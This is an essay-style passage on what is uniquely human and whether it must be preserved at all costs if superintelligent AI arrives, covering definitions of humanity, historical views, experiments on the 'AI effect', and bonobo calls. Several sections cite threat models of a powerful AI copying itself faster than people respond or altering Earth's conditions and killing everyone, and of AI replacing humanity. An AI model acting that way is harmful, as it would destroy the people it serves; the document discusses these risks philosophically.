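# What is uniquely human, and whether it must be preserved at all costs in an age of artificial superintelligence

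## The question and its terms

Human uniqueness is the idea that human beings have some attribute that nothing else in the world has. Philosophers and religious writers have proposed reason, language, love and moral responsibility, among others, and have often treated their chosen attribute as what makes human life worth protecting. Whether the attribute deserves protection is a separate question from whether the human beings who have it do. For most of history nobody had a practical reason to distinguish the two, because no other known creature had these attributes in full, and anything that wiped out human beings would have wiped out the attributes too.

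Artificial intelligence (AI) could break that link, above all if it reaches superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 1998 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. Critch and Krueger (2020) quote this definition in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* but decline to build on it, because they think a system with far fewer abilities could end the human species, for instance by copying itself faster than people can respond.

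If superintelligent systems arrive, machines might go on reasoning, making art and acting on moral grounds after humans have died out. People might also live on safely but hand over so much of their thinking that they can no longer do it themselves. By October 2026 no developer had shown a system that meets Bostrom's description, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that many scenarios of AI catastrophe depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated.

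The view that what is uniquely human must be preserved at all costs combines the claims that humans have something nothing else has, that it is worth keeping, and that no competing good could justify its loss. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others. A prior problem is that "humanity" refers to more than one thing.

### Three things called humanity

In its simplest sense, "humanity" means all living human beings. The philosopher Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, starts from this dictionary sense and notes that it makes extinction easy to define, since humanity ends when the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies. Sienicki and Sienicki apply the definition strictly. Even if a catastrophe killed billions and left the survivors unable to have children, humanity would not be extinct until the last survivor died.

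That strictness helps people estimate risks, but it leads to some odd conclusions. In a case Finneron-Burns calls Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but can never rebuild the population. By the species definition, humanity has survived. She doubts that people working to prevent extinction would take much comfort in this, and she seems right.

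Many people who talk about saving humanity seem, then, to mean more than living bodies, and may mean a set of attributes. The philosopher Johann Frick, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, lists complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, the making and enjoying of art, music and science, and a sense of history. If humanity consists in capacities like these, they don't have to be exercised by human beings. Humanity would continue if machines exercised all of them after every person had died, and it would end if people survived but lost them.

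Some writers on the long-term future use "humanity" to mean a lineage that begins with *Homo sapiens* and may continue into other kinds of beings. Bostrom used the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" in *Existential Risks* in 2002, and by 2013 he explicitly defined humanity this way instead of as the biological species. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, still explains existential risk as a threat of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or of permanent and drastic damage to its potential. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of present choices. In a footnote, they define "human" to cover *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with "at least comparable moral status", including those that belong to another species or are not biological.

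Bostrom argues for the wide definition on the grounds that the biological concept of a species does not capture what people have reason to value. Suppose human beings changed, through evolution or technology, until they could no longer interbreed with people alive today. He thinks this need not be a catastrophe in any sense, and might be very desirable, depending on what they had become.

The wide definitions of humanity overlap but do not match. Suppose a highly intelligent AI system with no consciousness kills everyone and then pursues some goal of its own. Because the system is intelligent and comes from Earth, humanity has not gone extinct on a literal reading of Bostrom's phrase. (He could still call the event an existential catastrophe, because his definition of that term also covers lost potential.) For Greaves and MacAskill, the answer depends on whether the system is a descendant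 and whether its interests count as much as a person's. On most views, the interests of a system that feels nothing do not. Toby Ord, in a passage from his book *The Precipice* (2020) that Finneron-Burns quotes, extends "humanity" to any "new kinds of moral agents" that people may give rise to, so for him the answer depends on whether the system can respond to right and wrong.

These footnotes matter for interpreting estimates of how many lives the future could hold. Greaves and MacAskill reproduce estimates for a civilization that stays on Earth for about a million years of 10<sup>14</sup> lives without digital minds and 10<sup>18</sup> with them. For a civilization spread across the Milky Way, the estimates are 10<sup>36</sup> without digital minds and 10<sup>45</sup> with them, a billion times more. Nearly all the "humans" in this largest scenario would be software, so the total is not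 a count of people in the ordinary sense. The figures that include digital minds also assume that such minds can be conscious. Greaves and MacAskill cite leading theories in the philosophy of mind to support this assumption, but nobody has established it.

Two people can therefore agree that human extinction must be avoided and still work against each other. One takes "human" to mean *Homo sapiens*, so she opposes any project to replace people with digital minds. The other takes it to mean the lineage. He might fund such a project because digital minds could reach other stars more easily than bodies can. He might even be drawn to AI successionism, the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir and should be allowed or helped to take its place.

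Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that "human extinction" has several meanings, which can lead to conflicting conclusions about the best future. In an earlier Salon article, Torres (2023) names two of them. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever, and final extinction happens if it also leaves no successors. The woman who opposes digital replacement wants to prevent terminal extinction, while the man who pays for it is content to prevent final extinction.

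Some researchers think the ambiguity can be left unsettled for now. Critch and Krueger ask whether humanity would be extinct in a world where no biological humans remain but computer emulations of human minds carry on. They leave the question open because they suspect the answer makes little difference to most current technical work on keeping humanity alive. They are probably right about that work, since a reliable way to shut down a dangerous AI system is worth having whichever definition one prefers. Their argument is weaker when the decision is whether to build successors at all, because people with different definitions will disagree about whether the plan would save humanity or end it.

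### Unique, universal, essential

Discussions of "what makes us human" mix up unique, universal and essential attributes. An attribute is unique if only humans have it. Cooking is an example, since no other known animal cooks its food, though many people, including newborns, have never cooked anything. An attribute is universal if all humans have it. The need for oxygen is universal but not unique, since dogs need it too. An attribute is essential if nothing that lacks it could be human. If "human" means a member of *Homo sapiens*, belonging to the species is essential by definition, so a visitor from another planet could be wise and kind and still not be human.

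If the ability to reason were necessary for being human, newborn babies and people with very advanced dementia would not be human beings, which hardly anyone will accept. It is safer to use "human being" for any living member of the species, whatever their abilities, and to treat reason as characteristic of human beings even though some may lack it.

An attribute can also stop being uniquely human without any change in humans, if a machine acquires it.

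### Value and moral status

An attribute can be unique, universal or essential without being good. Philosophers use the concept of final value to make that further judgment. In Frick's definition, something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, apart from any use it may be to anyone. Money is valuable for what it buys, but most people would say that friendship has final value, and would go on valuing a friend who had stopped being useful.

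Moral status differs from final value in that it applies only to beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. A cave painting may have final value, but it has no interests, so a vandal who scrapes it off the rock may wrong the people who love it but not the painting itself. A dog does have interests, and a man who kicks it wrongs the dog. Human attributes such as reason and love may likewise have final value, but they have no moral status themselves, though the beings who have them can. Greaves and MacAskill make moral status their condition for counting digital descendants as human, so the quality of the music those descendants compose matters only as evidence of whether they have interests that count.

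It also matters which thing has final value. Frick thinks humanity has it, but he does not think that valuing humanity requires wanting as many humans as possible, because one can cherish or protect a thing without wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns objects that there can be more humans but not more humanities, so the argument works only if it is about individual humans. It would then permit extinction, since the humans who exist will all die and nobody would be obliged to want others, though Frick told her that he does not intend this conclusion. She compares the Great Sphinx of Giza, which an admirer can protect without building a second one, with a forest, whose admirer has to keep planting because each tree dies. The forest comparison seems to preserve most of what Frick wanted, since a forest needs some new trees but not as many as possible, though it leaves open how few trees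 still make a forest.

### Four outcomes

People and attributes can each survive or perish, which gives four outcomes.

- **People and attributes both survive.** People live alongside superintelligent machines and still raise children, quarrel about politics, and write songs and proofs of their own.
- **People survive without the attributes.** Finneron-Burns imagines what she calls the Stupid Virus, an infection that removes everyone's ability to reason. The infected still belong to *Homo sapiens*, but complex language, art and science have gone. In another version there is no virus, and dependence on technology robs people of their intelligence.
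- **Successors carry the attributes on without people.** Everyone becomes an upload, a computer emulation that preserves the memories, skills, values and consciousness of the original mind. Or the last people die while conscious AI systems go on making discoveries, creating art and having emotions.
- **Both are lost.** Critch and Krueger point out that human bodies need a narrow range of air, temperature, water and food, and that machines do not. A powerful AI system could change those conditions across the planet and kill everyone as a side effect. If the machinery left running had no thought or feeling in it, the attributes would be gone as well.

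The table shows the verdict on each outcome under four definitions. The last column uses the definition Finneron-Burns herself defends: human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing.

| Has humanity survived if... | Species | Attributes | Lineage, including non-biological descendants | Species and attributes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people and attributes both survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
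| people survive without the attributes? | Yes | No | Yes, though doubtful if "intelligent life" is the test | No |
| successors carry the attributes on without people? | No | Yes | Yes, if they are descendants with comparable moral status | No |
| both are lost? | No | No | No | No |

All four definitions agree when people and attributes survive together or perish together. A person's horror at an asteroid strike that sterilizes the Earth is therefore poor evidence of which one that person values, because the strike destroys both. The Stupid Virus and the uploads are better tests because each removes either the people or the attributes and keeps the other. Someone who would mourn a world of thriving uploads as deeply as a dead planet values people, and values the attributes only so far as people have them. Someone who sees no loss in that world values the attributes and cares little about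 the species itself.

The table does not show which of them is right. Finneron-Burns concludes from her definition that a future of intelligent life without humans is no better than human extinction. But she chose the definition because it reflects what many people value about humans, so someone who values only the capacities will reject both the definition and the conclusion.

The four outcomes describe end states but not how the world reached them, a difference Torres marks by distinguishing going extinct from being extinct. Uploads might replace a population that volunteered for the procedure or one that an AI system killed. The outcomes also treat the attributes as a package, though some may well survive without others. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful influence over where civilization goes. They could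 still love and reason but would no longer govern themselves. A machine civilization might do superb science but feel nothing, which would preserve reason but not love. Whether that world is closer to the uploads or to the dead planet depends on which human attributes one hoped to save.

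## How ideas of what makes us human have changed

Anyone who wants to preserve uniquely human attributes first needs a list of them, and such lists have changed a good deal over the past 2,400 years. Most of the writers who made them also thought that some group of living people lacked the attribute they chose or had too little of it.

### From Aristotle to Kant

In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle says that other animals use their voices to signal pleasure and pain. He thinks only human beings have *logos*, a Greek word for both speech and reason, which lets them discuss what is useful or harmful and what is just or unjust. Later philosophers shortened his view to "rational animal". But Aristotle thought only free adult men had reason in full. In his account, a natural slave can follow reasoning but cannot deliberate, a woman can deliberate but without authority,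 and a child can deliberate only in an undeveloped way.

In the book of Genesis, God makes human beings, male and female, in his own image and gives them rule over the other animals. The passage does not define this image, so theologians proposed their own definitions. Augustine looked for it in memory, understanding and will. Thomas Aquinas, in the *Summa Theologiae* (thirteenth century), located it chiefly in the intellect. He concluded that angels bear the image more perfectly than people do, so he did not consider it unique to humans. He held that women bear the image in this main sense but not in a secondary one, because he believed that woman came from man as creatures come from God. The doctrine could also protect people. Later in Genesis, God forbids murder because the victim bears his image, and the prohibition applies regardless of the victim's intelligence.

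In 1486, the Italian philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola wrote a speech, now known as the *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, to open a public debate in Rome, but the pope stopped the debate. In the speech, God tells Adam that every other creature has a fixed nature but that Adam has none and must choose his own. He can sink to the level of the beasts or rise to that of the angels. Pico therefore defines humans by this freedom rather than by a skill, as Aristotle had. He writes that a man who misuses it by living for his stomach is a plant and not a human being. But an enslaved labourer in 1486 had few of the choices that Pico celebrates.

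René Descartes, in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), asked how anyone could tell a real person from a machine built to look and move like one, and proposed two tests. The machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched, but it could never arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, as even very unintelligent people can. It might also do some things better than any person, but it would fail at others. He argued that reason works in every kind of situation, whereas a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each. He thought animals failed both tests and had no reason at all. He excluded very few humans. He expressly included the mad, as well as deaf people who invent signs, though his tests don't work well for newborn babies.

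Of the tests for what makes us human, conversation has held up worst. *Humanity without superiority*, Schneider's essay about AI, includes the use of language among the things that people can no longer claim as theirs alone. Descartes would have taken a fluent machine as proof of a rational soul, because he could not see how else it could reply correctly to so many different remarks. Systems that learn from vast amounts of text can do this without a separate part for each reply. His inference from fluent speech to reason has therefore lost its support, whether or not these systems reason.

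Immanuel Kant made moral agency central. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), what matters is the capacity to act on a moral law that one gives oneself, and Kant ascribes it to every rational being, not only to humans. He saw that this made the human species hard to define. In *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), he remarks that nobody can state what is distinctive about human beings as rational beings, since this would require comparing two rational species and experience offers only one. (A superintelligent AI might supply the second, if it were rational in his sense.)

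Kant did not give everyone the respect his theory required. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he classed servants and all women as "passive citizens" without a vote. In a 1764 work, he dismissed a Black carpenter's remark, claiming that the man's colour proved him stupid.

### Darwin, Foucault and Wynter

Charles Darwin denied that any attribute separates humans cleanly from other animals. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he collected evidence of memory, curiosity, imagination and reasoning in animals, and concluded that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, is "one of degree and not of kind". He considered the moral sense the most important difference, but thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed as far as ours.

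Darwin opposed slavery and argued that all human races belong to one species. But he also ranked peoples from "savage" to "civilised", and predicted that the civilised races would exterminate and replace the savage ones. His theory of degrees counted everyone as human, but his readers could still use it to rank people.

In *The Order of Things* (1966), the French historian and philosopher Michel Foucault called "man" a recent invention. He meant that around 1800 European scholars began to treat the human being as both the one who knows and the thing to be known, and built biology, economics and the study of language around this idea. If that way of organising knowledge collapsed, he suggested, "man" would disappear like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. Foucault was writing about European thought and said little about the people whom Europeans had colonised.

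Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican writer and philosopher, took up his idea and put colonialism at the centre of it. In her 2003 essay *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*, she argues that Europeans described one kind of person, whom she calls Man, and then treated the description as true of the whole species. She traces two versions. In the Renaissance, Man was the rational political subject, and Europeans cast the Indigenous peoples of the Americas and enslaved Africans as his irrational opposites. In the nineteenth century, he became the winner of natural selection and of the market, and the losers were Black and colonised people, and later the poor and the jobless.

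One of Wynter's main cases is a debate held at Valladolid, in Spain, in 1550 and 1551. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used Aristotle's theory of natural slavery to defend the conquest of the Americas. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas replied that Indigenous people plainly had reason, since they had cities, laws and arts. Decades earlier, Las Casas had not defended Africans in the same way, and had proposed bringing them to the colonies as slaves to spare the Indigenous population. He later regretted this.

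Schneider concludes from Wynter's work that the "humanity" of human rights has always rested on superiority to other humans and has never included all of *Homo sapiens*. This is too strong as a claim about the wording of human rights documents, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 covers everyone. It is more convincing as a claim about practice, since Britain, France and Belgium all voted for the Declaration while denying many of its rights to people in their colonies.

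### The AI effect experiments

While the history covers what a few famous writers thought, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for the same kind of change happening within minutes in ordinary people. They became interested when the computer program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players of the board game Go. Santoro told Simmons (*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, 2023) that people discussing the news often seemed defensive and turned the conversation to what AI could not yet do.

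Santoro and Monin (2023) listed 20 human attributes, classing half as shared with AI and half as distinctive to humans.

| Shared with AI | Distinctive to humans |
|---|---|
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humor |
| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
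| Recognizing faces | Feeling happy |
| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

To check the classification, Santoro and Monin asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each attribute. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20, even computation, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones. In the main experiment, around 800 people read either an article titled "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did. Santoro and Monin call this the AI effect.

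They ran three more studies, bringing the total to 5,111 participants. One checked whether the effect came simply from thinking about a non-human thing in human terms. Another checked whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last, participants read no article, but a mention of advances in AI still raised the ratings.

The researchers had also expected people to play down the shared attributes, but participants who had just read about clever machines did not rate logic or language as any less essential to being human. Simmons describes the result as a narrowing of people's sense of human nature, which isn't quite right, since nothing on the list lost importance. Participants were also using "essential" loosely. Someone who rates humour highly probably still considers a humourless person human.

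Santoro and Monin ran the experiments in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they wonder whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened by them. Their list may also be out of date, because chatbots can now tell jokes and keep up a consistent manner, and some people may no longer think humour and personality are beyond machines.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found a partly opposite result in a later set of experiments, reported in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*. They studied agency, by which they mean the capacity to think and act, including planning and communication. In the first experiment, 240 people in China read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, or read nothing. They then rated seven abilities on a scale from 1, "more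 essential for robots", to 7, "more essential for humans". The average rating was 4.65 among those who read about capable robots, 5.01 among those who read nothing, and 5.20 among those who read about limited robots. The gap between the highest and lowest averages was a little over half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.59), which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect.

In a second experiment, with 350 people, reading about capable robots again lowered the ratings for agency. It did not change the ratings for experience, meaning the capacity to feel, have desires and have a personality. Santoro and Monin had found that people raised their ratings only for attributes that machines lack. Xu and colleagues instead found lower ratings for attributes that machines have, and no change in the others. They suggest that the choice of attributes explains part of the difference, because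 people mind sharing computation or the detection of sounds with a machine less than they mind sharing thought and morality. They also point out that both of their groups had read about robots, which may have kept the ratings for experience high in both.

The scale is probably also part of the explanation. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an attribute is to being human, while Xu and colleagues asked whether it is more essential for humans or for robots. Someone who has just learned that robots plan well may move planning towards the robot end without thinking it any less important in a person. Even after reading about capable robots, the average participant placed agency on the human side of the midpoint of 4. Xu and colleagues' experiments therefore test a related idea and are not a direct replication, but they show that the effect depends heavily on which attributes researchers list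 and how they word the question.

### A changing idea and a changing object

Some people conclude from this history that there is nothing to preserve. The argument runs as follows:

1. Ideas of what makes us human have changed repeatedly.
2. If some fixed thing made us human, ideas about it would not keep changing.
3. So no fixed thing makes us human, and there is nothing to preserve.

Ideas of what makes us human have changed, though it is easy to exaggerate how much. Aristotle, Aquinas, Descartes and Kant all gave reason a central place, and Aristotle's citizen arguing about justice is not very far from Kant's moral agent. Writers often disagreed more about which human attributes matter most than about which ones people have. A person can speak, choose a way of life and feel bound by duty, so Aristotle, Pico and Kant could each be partly right.

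The second premise is false, because an idea can change while its object stays the same. European naturalists long classed whales as fish, until Carl Linnaeus moved them to the mammals in 1758, but whales suckled their young both before and after the change. Similarly, people could talk, plan and feel guilty before anybody had theories about these abilities, and they kept the abilities as the theories changed. Foucault's "man" may well be a recent invention, but the people whom scholars studied under that name existed before it.

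The whale example has a limit, because a whale is unaffected by what naturalists call it. In *Self-Interpreting Animals* (1985), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues that human beings are partly made by how they understand themselves. Shame is one of his examples. A man can feel ashamed only if something strikes him as shameful, which depends on his view of what a decent person is like. Suppose he grew up believing that a grown man should never need help. When illness forces him to accept help with washing, he feels humiliated. If he comes to see dependence as an ordinary part of life, the feeling itself changes, not just the label he gives it.

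If Taylor is right, people in a society that came to regard reasoning as work for machines might take less pride in reasoning, teach it less and become worse at it. Some evidence suggests that people adjust their behavior to how they think machines will assess them. In the main study of *AI assessment changes human behavior*, 2,370 participants ranked attributes to present themselves to an assessor. Those assessed by an AI presented themselves as slightly more analytical than those assessed by a human. The shift reversed among people who had first written down a reason why an algorithm might take emotion and intuition into account. But the effects were very small (*r* = 0.06 for AI versus human assessors), and presenting oneself differently to an assessor is a much smaller change than becoming a different kind of person, which is what Taylor has in mind.

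The argument fails even with Taylor's point, which implies that some human attributes are not fixed. A thing can change constantly and still be worth preserving. Every generation of Welsh speakers has changed Welsh a little, but the language would still be lost if people stopped speaking it. To keep it alive, each generation has to learn it from the one before and be free to alter it, and nobody has to believe in a perfect, unchanging version. Something similar may be true of moral life or art. The history does, however, count against choosing one conception, such as Aristotle's or Kant's, and protecting it from change.

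### Moving the goalposts

A more suspicious argument is that people change the definition of the human whenever an animal or a machine meets it, so that they can go on feeling special. On this view, the definition serves our self-regard and gives us no reason to protect anything.

Discoveries about animals and advances in computing have led people to reconsider what is uniquely human. In 1960 Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees making tools, and the anthropologist Louis Leakey replied that scientists must now redefine tools, redefine man or accept chimpanzees as human. According to an essay in The Paris Review, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described chess in 1979 as a creative activity that required distinctly human intelligence. After a computer had played a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought."

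But people do not always redraw the definition. Darwin accepted that animals reason and did not look for a new barrier between them and us. An essay in the magazine Compact concedes that AI has undermined our status as the distinctive bearers of language, but treats this as a disaster to resist rather than a reason to care less about language. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone found a similar concession in a survey, which pilyoung summarises in *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*. They questioned 133 people before and after showing them ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions. Afterwards, people rated their own minds as more capable but the human mind in general as less unique. The higher rating of their own minds looks like self-regard, but the lower rating of human uniqueness is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always redefine humanity to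 keep it special.

The premise about motives is harder to test, because people may revise a definition in the same way whether they have learned something or are protecting their pride. A doctor who finds that a blood test for a disease is also positive in healthy people will look for a better test, and nobody accuses her of redefining the disease to suit herself. Hofstadter may have been in a similar position, because he had used chess as a sign of thought and then saw a machine play superb chess by searching through enormous numbers of moves.

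Xu and colleagues tried to measure the motive directly. In their second experiment, people who read about capable robots agreed more strongly that the difference between humans and machines was shrinking. This sense of threat statistically explained a small part of the drop in the ratings for agency, with an indirect effect of −0.08 and a confidence interval that barely excluded zero (−0.18 to −0.01). In the third experiment, 330 people read either that robots' behaviour shows agency similar to ours or that it does not. The first group rated agency as slightly less essential to humans. But the two texts also gave readers different information about robots, so the result cannot show that wounded pride caused the difference.

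Double standards are better evidence of self-regard. In Simmons's article, Monin complains that people dismiss each advance as mere mimicry and pattern matching, and ignore how much humans also learn by imitation. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments, with 1,708 participants in all, in which people liked the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when it was labelled as made by an AI. The difference was larger among those who believed that creativity is unique to humans. Because the artwork was the same, its appearance cannot explain the lower ratings. They could reflect prejudice, although some participants may reasonably have admired a painting more for the effort and feeling they believed went into it.

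Even if self-regard shapes our definition of what makes us human, that does not show that the attributes we choose have no value. A mother may start to talk about the importance of love only after a machine has beaten her at everything else. Her motive is a bit suspect, but love mattered before the machine arrived. A suspect motive gives us reason to distrust her ranking of the attributes and to look for other evidence of their value.

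Schneider raises a more practical version of the worry, which does not depend on anyone's motives. He recalls Augustine's warning to Christians not to stake their faith on a particular reading of Genesis, since a new discovery might disprove the reading and destroy their faith too. He thinks people who base human value on something only humans can do take the same risk, because no one can predict what machines will do next. The warning is sensible, but it applies only to people who think an attribute matters because nobody else has it. Someone who loves music for its own sake, for example, has no reason to value it less when a machine learns to compose.

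### People judged to lack the attribute

The history also supports a moral objection. Writers picked out an attribute they valued as uniquely human, and people with power decided that others lacked it and used this judgement to enslave, conquer or exclude them. According to this objection, anyone who now sets out to protect such an attribute will probably do the same.

Slavery and conquest fit the description only partly, since Sepúlveda was defending an empire rather than trying to preserve human reason. The eugenics movement fits it better. In the early twentieth century, its supporters wanted to protect the population's intelligence by stopping people they considered unintelligent from having children. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had labelled feeble-minded. Her school records later showed she had been an ordinary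 pupil. Under similar laws, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people.

It is less clear how much of the harm came from the favoured attribute itself. Schneider uses the phrase "grim convenience" to mean that rulers who want land and labour will look for some way to justify taking them. If so, a Spanish governor who could not appeal to reason would have appealed to religion or the right of conquest. Opponents of oppression have also appealed to reason. Las Casas defended Indigenous people by pointing to their reason, and Mary Wollstonecraft argued in 1792 that women had as much claim to reason as men and needed the education to use it. In such cases, it helped to correct the oppressors' factual errors.

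Some people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot deliberate in Aristotle's sense or give themselves a moral law in Kant's. If protection depends on having those abilities, even a perfectly accurate test would exclude them. In an essay on AI and dehumanization, the linguist Bender (2024) avoids some of this problem by defining "fully human" without requiring the ability to reason well. She uses the term to mean entitled to all human rights, equally in possession of an inner life and a point of view, and welcomed as one's full self. However, a person in an irreversible coma might not meet this definition if an inner life were a strict requirement.

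Giving up on human distinctiveness would not necessarily make people at the margins safer. Kim and McGill report in *AI-induced dehumanization* that when machines that act autonomously show social and emotional abilities, people attribute a humanlike mind to them, and then see other people as less human and treat them worse. The effect weakened when the machines also had abilities no human could have, which made the difference between machines and people obvious again. If this holds outside the experiments, a hotel guest who gets used to a charming robot may become ruder to the human receptionist.

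Studies of whether a common rival brings people together have had mixed results. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* cites research in which rising automation reduced prejudice between human groups, apparently because the machines made people more aware of being human. But Esade's *The invisible shift* describes studies by Waytz and colleagues in which people who feared automation were more likely to support punitive immigration policies. In one study, people who imagined a robot taking their job were more likely to decide that immigrant workers should be the first to lose their jobs. Fear of losing a livelihood may affect people differently from being reminded that they are human.

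The objection is much stronger against making people's protection depend on an attribute than against protecting the attribute where it exists. A government that wants its citizens to keep reasoning for themselves can pay for schools and libraries and let people take part in decisions, without having to find out who reasons badly and treat them worse. The eugenicists also claimed to be protecting intelligence, but they were willing to sacrifice other people's bodies and families to do it. A commitment to preserve an attribute "at all costs" has no built-in limit on such sacrifices.

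## What human beings have that animals and machines lack

Biology defines an animal as human by its ancestry, but few people have ancestry in mind when they talk about preserving humanity. The biological definition therefore does little to settle what belongs on a list of human attributes.

### A species without an essence

The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in 1986 that a species is unlikely to have an essence in the traditional sense, meaning an attribute that is both universal among its members and unique to them. Members of a species vary, partly because they develop in different conditions, so an attribute that all of them share is likely to occur in other species too. Hull allowed that some attributes are both universal and unique, but he called such cases "temporary, contingent and relatively rare". Even then, the attribute would not be what makes an animal a member of the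 species. A puppy that never learns to bark is still a dog, because its parents were dogs.

Hull also rejected a looser test, which counts an animal as human if it has enough of the attributes on a list. Taxonomists who had tried to sort organisms by clusters of attributes had found indefinitely many ways to divide them into species.

In *A Plea for Human Nature*, Machery (2008) accepts both points but thinks they defeat only one idea of human nature. He proposes instead that human nature is the set of properties that humans tend to have because of how their species evolved. Describing it is like writing a bird's entry in a field guide. The entry for humans would include walking on two legs and the capacity to speak, even though some people cannot speak. It would also include fear of sudden noises, even though many animals share it. It would leave out the belief that water is wet, because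 people learn that from experience.

Machery's account survives Hull's argument because it doesn't require the traits that make up human nature to be unique to humans or shared by all of them. That makes it of little use to someone who wants to preserve what is uniquely human. Machery also says there is nothing wrong with lacking a trait that belongs to human nature, and that human nature might change. He gives bias against outsiders as an example of a trait that could belong to it, and few people would want to preserve that at all costs.

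Kronfeldner (2018) argues in *What's Left of Human Nature?* that his definition is still too broad, because culture evolves as well as bodies. Burying the dead and carrying mobile phones are typical human habits, and requiring traits to be "evolved" does not reliably exclude them. She also doubts that "typical" has a fixed meaning, since one can make almost any trait typical by describing it more generally. No single language is typical of human beings, for example, but speaking some language is. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* adds a related complaint from the philosophers Tim Lewens and Grant Ramsey, that nothing in biology determines whether a typical trait is one that 51% of people have or 99%.

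Kronfeldner replaces the single idea of human nature with three. The first defines who is human by descent. The second describes the traits that are typical of human beings and that recur reliably over generations through biological inheritance. The third explains those traits by the inherited resources that help produce them. She would drop the phrase "human nature" because people have so often used it to treat others as less than human.

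The reviewer objects that some cultural habits, such as burying the dead, may be as stable as many inherited traits, so it is not clear why a description should leave them out. This is a good objection, and it matters here because much of what people hope to preserve in an age of superintelligence, such as science and music, is passed on through teaching. Human descent does not guarantee reason or love, so anyone interested in those attributes has to compare humans with animals and machines one attribute at a time.

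### Open-ended language

Many animals communicate, so the claim about language must be the narrower one that only human beings can combine a limited set of meaningful signs into an unlimited number of new messages, including messages that contain other messages ("She thinks that he knows that I lied").

Part of this ability is compositionality, which means building a larger meaning out of smaller ones. Berthet (2025), in *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality*, gives two examples. A "blond dancer" is someone who is blond and who dances, so the meanings add up. Linguists call this trivial compositionality. They call it nontrivial when one word changes what the other contributes, as in "bad dancer", which need not mean a bad person who dances. Some recent studies had suggested that animals have only the trivial kind.

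Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, looked for both kinds of compositionality in wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo. According to The New York Times (2025), Berthet recorded 400 hours of audio, capturing 567 single calls and 425 pairs, and for every call filled out a 336-item checklist about what was happening at the time. The team then analyzed the calls with a method from computational linguistics that infers a word's meaning from the contexts in which people use it. Every type of call appeared in at least one compositional combination, and three of the combinations were nontrivial.

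The dictionary is the weak point, because the researchers inferred each call's meaning from the circumstances in which bonobos produced it and did not check how other bonobos understood it. A scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, who had supervised the doctorates of two of the three researchers, says that someone will eventually have to ask the bonobos whether they agree. Researchers usually do this by playing a recording and watching how the animals react.

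If the result holds, nontrivial combination is not unique to humans. Surbeck and Townsend suggest in University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls* that the ancestors we share with bonobos already used compositionality extensively at least 7 million years ago. That inference assumes the two species inherited the ability instead of developing it separately. Other animals may have it too. "We don't know yet if bonobos are special," Berthet says in Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*. Combining calls in pairs is still far from unlimited language, and the study gives no reason to think that bonobos can keep nesting one combination inside another.

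### Cumulative culture

*What is cumulative cultural evolution?* lists tool-making and the memory of particular past events among the abilities that scientists no longer consider uniquely human. It presents cumulative culture as the leading candidate to replace them. In the psychologist Michael Tomasello's version of the claim, someone invents a primitive tool or practice, others copy it, someone improves it, and others copy the improvement. A stronger version is that only humans learn from one another skills that none of them could have invented alone. For example, nobody could work out how to split the atom from scratch in one lifetime, but students can learn how in a few years.

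Some researchers think apes cannot do this even on a small scale. They argue that an ape who seems to copy a technique is usually reinventing it, with a hint from others about where to look. A fair test therefore needs a skill that apes do not invent on their own.

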